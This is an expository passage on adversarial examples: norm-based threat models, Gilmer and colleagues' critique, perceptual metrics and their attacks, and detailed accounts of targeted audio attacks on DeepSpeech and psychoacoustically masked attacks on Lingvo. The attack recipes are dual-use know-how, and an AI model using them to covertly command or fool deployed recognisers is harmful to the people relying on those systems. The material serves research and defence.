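People who watch a pirated boxing match want the attack to succeed, so they will put up with cropping or a wide border, and real pirates have even filmed a television screen. In other cases a cruder method works better than a small perturbation. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway. A driver who alters a number plate so that a speed camera misreads it only ensures that a person will look at the photograph, but a spray that overexposes the plate makes it unreadable to that person too.

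An invisible change can still help an attacker, who may go unnoticed for longer or find it easier to deny the attack. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change will usually settle for a visible one, so a defence that stops only invisible changes gives little protection. Borji (2022) adds, in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, that nobody watches the inputs to a system built to check millions of faces automatically.

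Mahmood and colleagues later imagined a dishonest printer who adds faint noise to the bubbles on a ballot, which is perhaps the best candidate for the empty row of the table. This attacker doesn't strictly need an indistinguishable change, because voters never see the unaltered ballot and the bubble only has to look normal to them. But a cap on the change to each pixel is a sensible limit here, since a dark spot in an empty bubble would stand out. In the digital tests of *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026), L-infinity attacks were the most effective black-box attacks on ballot classifiers, and attacks that changed a single pixel were the least effective. The attacker's access also mattered greatly, as PGD examples made on a different model generally failed.

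Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether resisting attacks within a norm budget helps a network against an attacker who only has to preserve the image's content. They took Mądry's MNIST network, the best defence at the time under the L-infinity rules, and changed only the background (pixels more than two steps from any bright part of the digit). The digits were still easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network after a median of six tries, and required no knowledge of how the network worked.

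### Attackers who change nothing

In the simplest attack in the paper, the attacker submits ordinary, unperturbed images until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and it works against any classifier that makes errors. Twitter users fooled an app that detects hot dogs in much the same way, using everyday objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone.

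A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this attack easier. An attacker choosing test images at random would need about 13 tries on average to find an error in Tsipras and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but only about 5 in their adversarially trained one. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that one should presume a system is less secure if its test error has risen.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point, and the paper gives his view separately. He argues that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. FGSM picks one point near each image, and these points have zero total volume in the space of possible inputs. Yet an undefended network misclassifies most of them, and other networks misclassify many of them too.

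He would choose between networks by estimating how often an attacker will be present. Suppose an ordinary network classifies 95% of clean images and no attacked images correctly, while a defended one classifies 87% and 49% correctly. If a share p of the inputs comes from attackers, the defended network is better when 49p exceeds 8(1 − p), or when p is above 14%. For a defence by Kannan and colleagues, the threshold was 7.1%. The calculation is a good way to decide whether a loss of clean accuracy is worthwhile, but it assumes that attackers keep to the rules used in the test. If some search for natural errors instead, the threshold rises.

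### The case for a toy problem

According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow's 2014 paper proposed the L-infinity budget as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, because nobody has to relabel the altered images, in the hope that a solution would carry over to harder problems. But the best defences train directly against the norm used in the test, and Gilmer and colleagues see little sign that they help against other attacks. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about their paper, suggests that the problem is popular partly because it fits into one short equation and requires no knowledge of any application.

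In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Goodfellow, Mądry and Kurakin, accept that norm budgets are "highly limited" and do not match real threats. They still defend research that uses these budgets, partly because a precise threat model makes a claim falsifiable. If a defence is claimed to withstand every L2 perturbation of up to 1.5, a single adversarial example of size 1.4 refutes the claim, but one of size 3 does not. With a limit such as "must not look suspicious", attackers and defenders could argue about every image. Certificates and leaderboards also depend on this precision.

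Gilmer and colleagues reply that the toy problem has not been easy to evaluate. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard, so it is infeasible in practice for large networks, and three papers had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than reported. This is a fair complaint about the early results, but researchers could find those weaknesses only because the claims were exact enough to test.

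Carlini and colleagues also argue that a network that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations "necessary but not sufficient" when introducing RobustBench. The reasoning is that an attacker who may make any change that preserves the content may also make a tiny one, so a defence that fails against tiny changes fails against this attacker too. The argument is convincing for an attacker who can upload an exact image file and knows the model or a close substitute. It is much weaker for an attacker with a sticker and no access to the model, who may be unable to produce the tiny change. Most published attacks on traffic signs failed against commercial cars, although the classifiers inside those cars may well be vulnerable to small digital perturbations.

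The last defence of the norm gives up the claim to security. Carlini and colleagues list two other reasons to study worst-case errors:

- Random testing misses rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attack searches for one.
- Networks match or beat people on some image benchmarks, yet perturbations that people can ignore reduce their accuracy to the level of guessing. This suggests that networks and people recognise objects in different ways.

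Gilmer and colleagues recommend the same, and would present most of this research as a contribution to machine learning rather than security. For example, the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues on non-robust features would be just as informative if nobody ever attacked a classifier this way. But researchers who present a defence as a security measure need to identify a plausible attacker.

### Why resisting one norm can conflict with resisting another

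One response is to train a classifier to resist several kinds of perturbation at once. Tramèr and Boneh prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) that this can be impossible. Their proof uses an artificial task from Tsipras and colleagues, in which one strong feature usually equals the label (+1 or −1) and many weak, noisy features lean slightly towards it.

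With 10,000 weak features that average 0.03 times the label, as in the earlier example, the label +1 gives a sum of about 300, give or take 100. Consider two attackers:

- An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 can move the sum from about 300 to about −300, but can hardly change the strong feature.
- An attacker with an L1 budget of 2, which limits the sum of all the absolute changes, can reverse the strong feature from +1 to −1. Spent on the weak features, the same budget would move their sum by only 2.

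A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore resists the L-infinity attack but fails against the L1 attack, and one that uses only the weak features does the opposite. Using both kinds of feature does not help. After the L-infinity attack, an example labelled +1 usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that point to −1. An example labelled −1 looks exactly the same after the L1 attack, so any answer the classifier gives is wrong for one of the two. Its average error under the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

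Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L-infinity perturbations combined with small rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

The conflict was much milder on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, they used an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 2,000/255, enough to turn seven pixel values from black to white. To train against both, they attacked each image both ways and kept the version with the higher loss. The last column gives accuracy when the attacker can use whichever attack works on each image.

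| Training | Clean | L-infinity attack | L1 attack | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If resisting L-infinity attacks did not conflict with resisting L1 attacks, one network could reach 66.2% in the last column, so resisting both lowered accuracy by about 5 points. That is far less than the theorem allows for its artificial task. A much bigger problem, shown in the first row, is that L-infinity training gave little protection against L1 attacks. It gave even less against rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels, which left accuracy at 8.9%. Training against both L-infinity attacks and these movements raised accuracy under the worse of the two to 65.7%, compared with 71.0% if there were no conflict.

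Training against two kinds of attack does not protect a model equally well against mixtures of them. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation and shift with a smaller L-infinity perturbation, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Training also takes longer with each attack added, and a real attacker may use one that was not included.

### LPIPS and perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to avoid listing attacks by replacing the norm with a learned measure of how different two images look. The measure, called LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), compares how a neural network responds to the two images:

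1. The program runs both images through a network such as AlexNet and records the outputs of every layer.
2. At each position in a layer, it takes the list of values from all the channels and rescales it to length 1.
3. It divides each layer's values by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
4. It joins all the layers into one long list per image and takes the Euclidean distance between the two lists.

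For example, if a layer has two channels with the values 3 and 4 at some position, the rescaled values are 0.6 and 0.8. A second image with the values 6 and 8 there has the same rescaled values, so that position adds nothing to the distance. If the second image had the values 4 and 3 instead, the position would add to the distance, because the ratio between the channels would be different.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS against human perception by showing people online a photograph and an altered version for one second each and asking whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for each kind and strength of attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who saw a difference. This correlation is strong, but it was calculated from averages over many images and could be much weaker across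 individual images.

An LPIPS budget has no simple clipping step like the one for L-infinity, because a change to one pixel affects the network's response to many others. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximise the classifier's error minus a penalty that is zero inside the budget and grows with the distance outside it. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this attack in place of the PGD attack used in Mądry's method.

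They then tested the networks on attacks that this training had not used. The spatial attack moves pixels slightly, and the recolouring attack changes the colours across the image. The CIFAR-10 budgets were 8/255 for L-infinity and 1 for L2.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | Spatial | Recolouring | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
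| All four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| Perceptual, LPIPS from the network in training | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| Perceptual, LPIPS from AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

Perceptual training did at least as well in the last column as training on all four attacks, and took about a quarter of the time. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with five attacks, it reached 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L-infinity training. The drawbacks were lower accuracy under L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 and a considerable loss of accuracy on clean images, from 94.8% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 71.6% in the last row.

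The networks also remained weak against the LPIPS attack itself, which reduced the best accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on the ImageNet subset. Perceptual training thus gives modest robustness to more kinds of change. It also answers only part of the criticism by Gilmer and colleagues, because LPIPS is a better measure of what people notice, but an attacker who covers a sign or crops a video does not need to hide the change.

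### Attacks on learned distances

LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so an attacker can fool it too. *E-LPIPS* (2019) reports an attack that moves an image towards a completely different one while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original small. This is the more serious failure for a budget, because a visibly different image then counts as a permitted change. The paper also demonstrates the reverse failure, in which a barely visible change produces a large LPIPS distance and a test with an LPIPS budget would wrongly exclude it. The paper proposes averaging LPIPS over many random transformations of the two images, which made both attacks much less effective.

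Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, measured the reverse failure on 12,227 sets of three images, each with a reference and two distorted copies. In each set, everyone asked had chosen the same copy as more like the reference. Ghildyal and Liu changed each pixel value in that copy by at most about 4 brightness steps, until the similarity metric rated the other copy as closer to the reference. They counted only sets where the metric's rating had matched people's choice before the attack.

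| Measure | Agreed with people before the attack | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |

LPIPS therefore measures similarity more accurately for ordinary distortions but less accurately for deliberate ones. Gilmer and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2018, noting that the best similarity measures relied on the same kind of network whose robustness researchers wanted to test.

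Later work makes the measures more robust. *R-LPIPS* (2023) applies adversarial training to LPIPS, and *LipSim* (2023) offers a distance with a provable guarantee. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to judge which of two images is more similar to a third, and compares its choices with people's. The choices of one version of CLIP matched people's 85.1% of the time on clean images and 0.0% under an L-infinity attack of 4/255. After adversarial training with the same budget, the figures were 91.1% and 71.8%, so the training improved clean performance instead of reducing it. But this robust substitute for the norm depends on L-infinity training, so researchers must still choose a norm and a budget.

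### Threat models in 2025 and 2026

Official guidance mostly follows the approach that Gilmer and colleagues recommended. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. In Europe, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to cause errors with specially crafted inputs, without limiting how far these may differ from ordinary ones. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft standard related to the EU AI Act, also covers adversarial examples. It reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, and its publication is listed for January 2027.

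Some researchers have taken similar positions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes attackers by their access, knowledge, persistence and physical proximity, and warns against comparing success rates across different threat models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, still defines an adversarial example by a norm and a radius, but adds that this definition is a threat model, not a complete theory of what looks similar.

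Most experiments on image classifiers still use norm budgets, and L-infinity is the most common default. The main CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench uses it, as do recent attacks on commercial vision-language models. It has also spread to robotics. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), a theoretical paper on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions, uses PGD with an L-infinity budget and calls it "the field-standard threat model".

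## Carlini and Wagner's attack on the DeepSpeech transcriber

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, an open-source program from Mozilla that turns speech into text. By adding quiet noise to a recording, they could make DeepSpeech transcribe it as any sentence they chose. They limited the noise's L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any one audio sample, explicitly following the convention for images, and expressed that limit in decibels.

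### From a sound wave to letters

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that trace the sound wave. DeepSpeech works with 16,000 samples per second. Each sample is a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767, and silence is 0. A five-second clip therefore has 80,000 samples, about as many numbers as a colour photograph of 163 by 163 pixels.

Most automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems first convert the samples into a short description of the frequencies present at each moment. Carlini's later version of the attack code shows how DeepSpeech does this:

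1. The program cuts the recording into overlapping frames of 512 samples. A new frame starts every 320 samples, which makes 50 frames per second.
2. For each frame, a Fourier transform computes how much energy the sound has at each frequency.
3. The program adds up the energy in a set of frequency bands and takes the logarithm of each total.
4. A further transform condenses these logarithms into 26 numbers, known as mel-frequency cepstral coefficients.

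A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one frame to the next, then processes the frames in order. For each frame, it outputs a probability for each letter, the space, and a "blank" symbol that stands for no character. This produces 50 sets of probabilities per second of audio, which the program must then turn into a sentence.

### CTC and the alignments of a word

The training data doesn't include the times at which each letter begins and ends, and people speak at different speeds. DeepSpeech handles this with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Hannun (2017) explains in detail in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*. An alignment assigns one symbol, which may be a blank, to every frame of audio. Merging repeated symbols and then removing the blanks gives the transcript. A double letter needs a blank between its two letters, since otherwise "hello" would come out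 as "helo".

Suppose a recording has three frames, and the network gives these probabilities:

| Symbol | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| o | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| blank (–) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Five alignments produce the word "no". The probability of each is the product of its three entries:

| Alignment | Probability |
|---|---|
| n n o | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
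| n o o | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
| n o – | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036 |
| n – o | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168 |
| – n o | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 |
| Total | 0.519 |

The CTC loss is minus the natural logarithm of the total, here about 0.66. It falls as the word becomes more probable, whichever alignments contribute. With four frames the same word has 15 alignments, and a text of 50 letters over 100 frames has around 10⁴⁰. The program works through the frames in order and merges alignments that have reached the same point in the text, so it can compute the loss and its gradient with little computation and without listing every alignment.

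Finding the most probable sentence is harder, and programs use one of two shortcuts. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol in each frame and converts the sequence to text. Beam search keeps several candidate texts and adds up the probabilities of the alignments that produce each one. The two methods can give different results. If each of two frames gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6, greedy decoding picks two blanks and returns an empty text. But the three alignments that produce "a" have a combined probability of 0.64, against 0.36 for the empty text, so beam search returns "a".

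### Earlier attacks on speech recognition

Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, designed voice commands that a speech recogniser would understand but people would hear as noise. Their strongest version used full knowledge of Sphinx, an older open-source recogniser without a neural network. They played one such command, "okay google, take a picture", 100 times through a loudspeaker half a metre from a microphone, and Sphinx recognised it 82 times. When they asked people online to transcribe the hidden commands, only 1 of 377 answers had the right meaning.

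These sounds have no original recording, so there is no perturbation to measure. They are also plainly audible, and a listener who cannot understand the noise may still wonder where it came from.

In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) altered existing speech to raise the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words. Because a count has no useful gradient, their loss multiplies the error rate by a smooth measure of how narrowly the network prefers its current transcription. They limited the L-infinity norm of the change to the spectrogram (a grid of energy by time and frequency), not the waveform. At their smallest perturbation limit, this loss produced 2.3 times the word error rate of an attack that used CTC loss. In a listening test, about 100 people could tell the altered clips from the originals 53.73% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

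Houdini could also make the network output something close to a chosen sentence, but only if that sentence sounded like the original. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" and the target "a green thank saint frenzier", the network returned "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded less like the original, the network still transcribed the recording wrongly, but its output was often not close to the target. Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks seemed "much more challenging" for speech than for the image tasks they had tried.

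Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, achieved targeted attacks on a classifier that recognises ten spoken words, such as "yes" and "stop". They believed that no attacker could efficiently compute a gradient through the frequency features, so they used a genetic algorithm. It starts with many noisy copies of a clip. In each round, it favours the copies for which the classifier gives the target word a higher probability, combines them in pairs, and adds a little new noise. Within 500 rounds, 87% of the attacks succeeded. When 23 listeners heard the altered clips, 89% of their answers still gave the original word.

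The attack changed only the lowest 8 of each sample's 16 bits. This limits the change in each sample to 255 steps, which is effectively an L-infinity budget.

A classifier that chooses among ten words is a much easier target than a transcriber, which can output more than 200 trillion different ten-character strings using 26 letters and a space. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the transcription matched the target exactly. They had little interest in untargeted attacks, since making a transcriber misspell "sentence" as "sentense" hardly helps an attacker.

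### The L-infinity norm in decibels

Carlini and Wagner measure a perturbation δ by its peak relative to the peak of the original recording x:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(‖δ‖∞ / ‖x‖∞)

The decibel value is negative when the perturbation's peak is lower than the recording's. Every 20 dB is a factor of ten, so at −20 dB the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the recording's. At −31 dB, it is 10^(−31/20), or about 2.8%, of the recording's peak. If the loudest sample in the clip has a magnitude of 10,000, no sample changes by more than about 282.

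The usual image budget of 8/255 is 3.1% of the pixel range, or about −30 dB on the same scale. But the image budget is relative to the largest possible pixel value, even in a dark photograph, while the audio figure is relative to the loudest moment in that particular clip.

Some researchers state the limit on an audio perturbation in raw sample steps rather than decibels. *WaveGuard* (2021), a paper on defending speech recognisers, quotes a limit of 100 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and describes 500 as fairly perceptible. A change of 100 is −46 dB relative to a clip that peaks at 20,000, but −26 dB relative to one that peaks at 2,000.

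### Lowering the cap step by step

The attack needs the gradient of the CTC loss with respect to every audio sample, which Alzantot and colleagues had thought unavailable. But each step in the feature calculation is an ordinary formula, and Carlini's code implements them all in software that differentiates automatically. The program can then compute the gradient by working back from the loss through the network and the features.

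Carlini and Wagner report that minimising the perturbation's peak and the CTC loss for the target sentence together often leads to oscillation without settling, as it had with images. This happens because the peak depends only on the sample changed the most. Suppose the perturbation changes two samples by 100 and 99. Only the change of 100 counts towards the peak, so the program lowers it, perhaps to 97. The other change is not restrained, and may rise to 102 if the CTC loss favours a larger one. At the next step, the program lowers the second change and the first may rise. With 80,000 samples, this can continue indefinitely.

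They solved the problem by making the peak a fixed limit and minimising something smoother inside it:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, t), with dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

Here t is the target sentence, c sets how much weight the transcription gets, and τ is the cap. The squared L2 norm takes every sample into account, so the program no longer concentrates on one sample while ignoring the rest. The attack then lowers the cap in stages:

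1. It starts with a cap loose enough to make the target easy to reach.
2. It adjusts the perturbation until DeepSpeech returns exactly the target sentence.
3. It saves this version, lowers the cap and continues from there.
4. When it can no longer reach the target, it keeps the last version that worked.

In Carlini's later code, the cap drops to 80% of its current value each time the attack succeeds, so a cap of 2,000 steps would fall to 1,600, then 1,280, then 1,024. Each cut lowers the cap by about 1.9 dB. Like Szegedy and colleagues' attack on images, this one starts with a chosen outcome and looks for the smallest perturbation that produces it.

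The search took up to 5,000 steps, or about an hour on one graphics processor. Running ten attacks at once reduced this to a few minutes each. In a talk on the attack, Carlini and Wagner say they also had to add random noise during the search, because rounding the samples to whole numbers could otherwise undo the result.

### Any sentence from any recording

Carlini and Wagner used the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded sentences, and picked 10 wrong transcriptions at random as targets for each. All 1,000 attacks succeeded. The mean perturbation was −31 dB relative to the clip's peak, but the 95% interval ran from −15 dB (about 18% of the peak) to −45 dB (about 0.6%), a roughly thirtyfold difference.

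They then replaced the CTC loss with one that stops optimizing symbols that are already correct. If the target is "ABCD" and DeepSpeech already returns "ABCX", only the last letter has to change, but lowering the CTC loss also makes the "A" even more like an "A". The new loss is computed separately for each frame. It is zero when the target symbol scores higher than every other symbol, and otherwise equals the difference between the highest score and the target's. Each frame also has its own weight, so that one difficult letter does not require a louder perturbation everywhere.

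This kind of loss requires a fixed assignment of symbols to frames. The attack therefore uses CTC loss first to find an alignment, then keeps that alignment while making the perturbation quieter. This lowered the mean perturbation from −31 to −38 dB, or from 2.8% to 1.3% of the peak, but the improvement holds only for greedy decoding. The new loss reaches its minimum once each symbol in the chosen alignment is the most likely one in its frame. That is enough for greedy decoding, but beam search also counts other alignments. With beam search, the transcription was often closer to the target than to the original sentence, but not an exact match.

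The same method works on other tasks:

| Task | Perturbation | Share of the clip's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to another sentence, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Speech to another sentence, improved loss, greedy decoding | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Speech to text at 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 12.6% |
| Classical music to a sentence | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech to silence | about −45 dB | 0.6% |

DeepSpeech returns at most one character per frame, which limits it to 50 characters per second. The attack on the five-second music clips, which contained no speech, needed 20,000 steps.

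Making DeepSpeech transcribe speech as silence was by far the easiest task. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why longer recordings were easier to attack. A long sentence contains many sounds, so the attacker can suppress the unwanted ones and keep those that fit the target, whereas a short sentence requires the attacker to create new sounds. Longer targets made the attack harder, with each extra character requiring about 0.1 dB more distortion.

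### Why 3% can be easier to hear than to see

A −31 dB perturbation in a recording and an 8/255 perturbation in a photograph are nearly the same fraction of their respective scales, but one may be more noticeable than the other.

The decibel figure uses only the loudest sample in the whole clip, so it doesn't account for pauses in speech. If a clip peaks at 10,000 but its background noise between words stays below 50, a perturbation of 282 is more than five times the level of that background. A loud vowel might cover the perturbation, but the background noise in a pause would not.

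People also don't hear individual samples. A viewer can look at a single pixel, whose value is the brightness of one spot, but a sound gets its pitch and character from how thousands of samples vary together. Changing one sample by 282 makes at most a faint click, while changing every sample by 282, up or down at random, makes a continuous hiss, even though both changes have the same L-infinity norm.

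Carlini and Wagner compare −31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. They call the perturbation nearly inaudible but report no listening test. Carlini's *Audio Adversarial Examples* web page has recordings to compare, and there he describes the difference as subtle and tells visitors to listen closely for it. The paper's claim that the two recordings are over 99.9% similar probably refers to power, which is proportional to the square of the amplitude, since 0.028² is about 0.0008, or 0.08%.

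Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, had 18 people judge altered voice commands and found that the usual measures, including this decibel measure, did not reliably predict what listeners noticed. Their demonstration page notes that earlier research had treated anything below −32 dB as acceptable, and it includes samples around that level with easily audible perturbations. But they tested perturbations that had to work on any recording of a given word, and such perturbations need to be larger. In their first trials, perturbations made for a single recording seemed imperceptible to them. Later attacks on speech recognition shaped the noise to fit human hearing instead of relying on its peak level.

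### One large step is not enough

The success of FGSM on images was Goodfellow's main evidence that networks behave almost linearly near an image. Carlini and Wagner tried the same single step on audio. The CTC loss for the target sentence fell quickly at first, faster than along the path to a known adversarial example, but it soon levelled off. DeepSpeech returned the target when the loss was below about 10, and the loss never came near that value. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the logarithms in the features and the many iterations of the recurrent network, and conclude that linearity does not hold for audio.

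The difference between FGSM's results on images and on speech is partly due to comparing untargeted attacks with targeted ones. FGSM could still make DeepSpeech mistranscribe a sentence when any error would do, and on ImageNet a single step almost never produces a label chosen in advance.

### Noise, compression and loudspeakers

Random noise too weak to affect the transcription of ordinary speech was enough to make the quietest perturbations fail. Carlini and Wagner made an example that survived random noise at −30 dB by optimising over many draws of the noise (expectation over transformation), which made the perturbation about 10 dB louder, or roughly three times as large. To make an example that survived MP3 compression, they ignored the compressor when computing the gradient, as in the attack on rounding defences. This made the perturbation about 15 dB louder, or between five and six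 times as large.

None of Carlini and Wagner's examples still worked when played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone, so the attacker had to supply the sound file directly. The hidden commands of 2016 survived playback because Carlini and colleagues repeatedly played and recorded the sound while building it, and corrected for the difference each time.

The attack was also white-box, and Carlini and Wagner tested it on only one model, leaving open whether their examples would fool another transcriber. Cisse and colleagues had shown a few altered clips that Google's voice application badly mistranscribed, but those attacks only had to cause an error, not produce a specific sentence. Mozilla's *Project DeepSpeech* has since been discontinued, and its code was archived in June 2025. Recent attacks mostly target newer systems such as OpenAI's Whisper.

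## Hiding the perturbation below the threshold of hearing

An L-infinity budget allows a perturbation to be as strong in a pause, where nothing covers it, as in the middle of a word. But a loud tone can hide a much stronger noise if the two occur at the same moment and have a similar pitch. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used this effect to hide perturbations in speech in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They used the L-infinity norm only in the first stage of their two-stage attack.

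### The masking threshold

In frequency masking, a loud sound (the masker) makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. At each frequency and moment, the masking threshold is the level below which the original recording hides an added sound. MP3 encoders use these thresholds to decide which parts of a recording to discard, and an attacker can use them to decide where to put the perturbation.

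Qin and colleagues compute the threshold in four steps:

1. The program cuts the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, about an eighth of a second each, and measures the level at each frequency. It sets the loudest level to 96 dB, since a sound file does not determine how loudly someone will play it.
2. It finds the maskers. These are peaks in the spectrum that people could hear in silence and that are the loudest sound within half a Bark. (The Bark scale divides the range of hearing into 24 bands that reflect how the ear separates frequencies.)
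3. For each masker, it calculates how loud a sound the masker can hide at each nearby frequency.
4. It adds up the power of these individual thresholds and of the threshold in quiet, which is the faintest sound people can hear when there is no other.

A masker of P dB at position b on the Bark scale hides sounds at its own frequency up to P − 6.025 − 0.275b dB. This limit drops by 27 dB for each Bark below the masker. If P is over 40, the limit drops more slowly above the masker, by 27 − 0.37(P − 40) dB per Bark, so a loud tone hides higher sounds better than lower ones.

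Suppose the masker is a tone at 1,000 Hz, or 8.5 Bark, with a level of 80 dB. The threshold at 1,000 Hz is 80 − 6.0 − 2.3, or about 71.6 dB. It is 27 dB lower at one Bark below the tone and 12.2 dB lower at one Bark above it. The table compares these thresholds with a noise of 50 dB at every frequency, first during the tone and then in silence.

| Frequency | Threshold during the tone | Excess of the noise | Threshold in silence | Excess of the noise |
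|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 Hz | 44.6 dB | 5.4 dB | 4.0 dB | 46.0 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 71.6 dB | 0 | 3.4 dB | 46.6 dB |
| 1,170 Hz | 59.4 dB | 0 | 2.8 dB | 47.2 dB |

During the tone, the noise is audible only at 850 Hz, and only slightly. At 1,000 Hz it could be 21.6 dB louder, or about twelve times the amplitude, and still be inaudible. When the tone stops, the noise is far above the threshold at all three frequencies.

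The masking loss is the average excess over all frequencies, counting any level below the threshold as zero. For the three frequencies in the table, it is 1.8 dB during the tone and 46.6 dB in silence. Because the loss ignores everything below the threshold, the attack gains nothing by making an inaudible part of the perturbation even quieter. (In practice, Qin and colleagues compare powers instead of decibels, because the logarithms made the gradients unstable.)

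### Why the attack needs two stages

The first stage closely follows Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, with gradient-sign steps and an L-infinity limit that tightens after each success.

The second stage removes the limit and minimises a combined loss:

loss = network loss for the target sentence + α × masking loss

The weight α starts at 0.05. Every 20 iterations, the program raises α by a fifth if the transcription matches the target, which penalizes the audible parts of the perturbation more heavily. Every 50 iterations, it lowers α by a fifth if the transcription doesn't match. The perturbation can therefore grow where the speech hides it and shrink elsewhere.

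Qin and colleagues found it difficult to minimise the masking loss without first limiting the size of the perturbation. A large perturbation may exceed the threshold at many frequencies, and the program would have to remove the excess without losing the target sentence. After the first stage, the perturbation is small and already produces the target sentence, so the program has much less to change. They observed this difficulty with their own optimiser and did not prove that a single stage must fail.

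### What listeners heard

Qin and colleagues attacked Google's Lingvo speech recogniser using 1,000 audiobook clips, each with a target sentence about as long as the original. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered clips as their target sentences, but it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without a mistake.

For the listening study, the researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed questions with obvious answers. They chose 100 clips and attacked each with their own method and with Carlini and Wagner's. Each participant took one of three 20-question tests and could replay the clips through headphones.

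| Test | Clean clip | L-infinity attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners who heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Listeners who picked out the original when they heard it beside this clip | | 82% | 66% |
| Listeners who judged this clip identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The first test is closest to a real attack, because a victim rarely has the original for comparison. The difference between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant. But in the second test, guessing would give 50%, so listeners could sometimes tell the masked version from the original. The figures for the L-infinity attack do not support Carlini and Wagner's description of their perturbation as nearly inaudible.

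### The earlier attack on Kaldi

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) had already used masking against Kaldi, an open-source recogniser in which a neural network scores short units of sound and a separate search finds the most likely words. They took their thresholds from MP3 compression.

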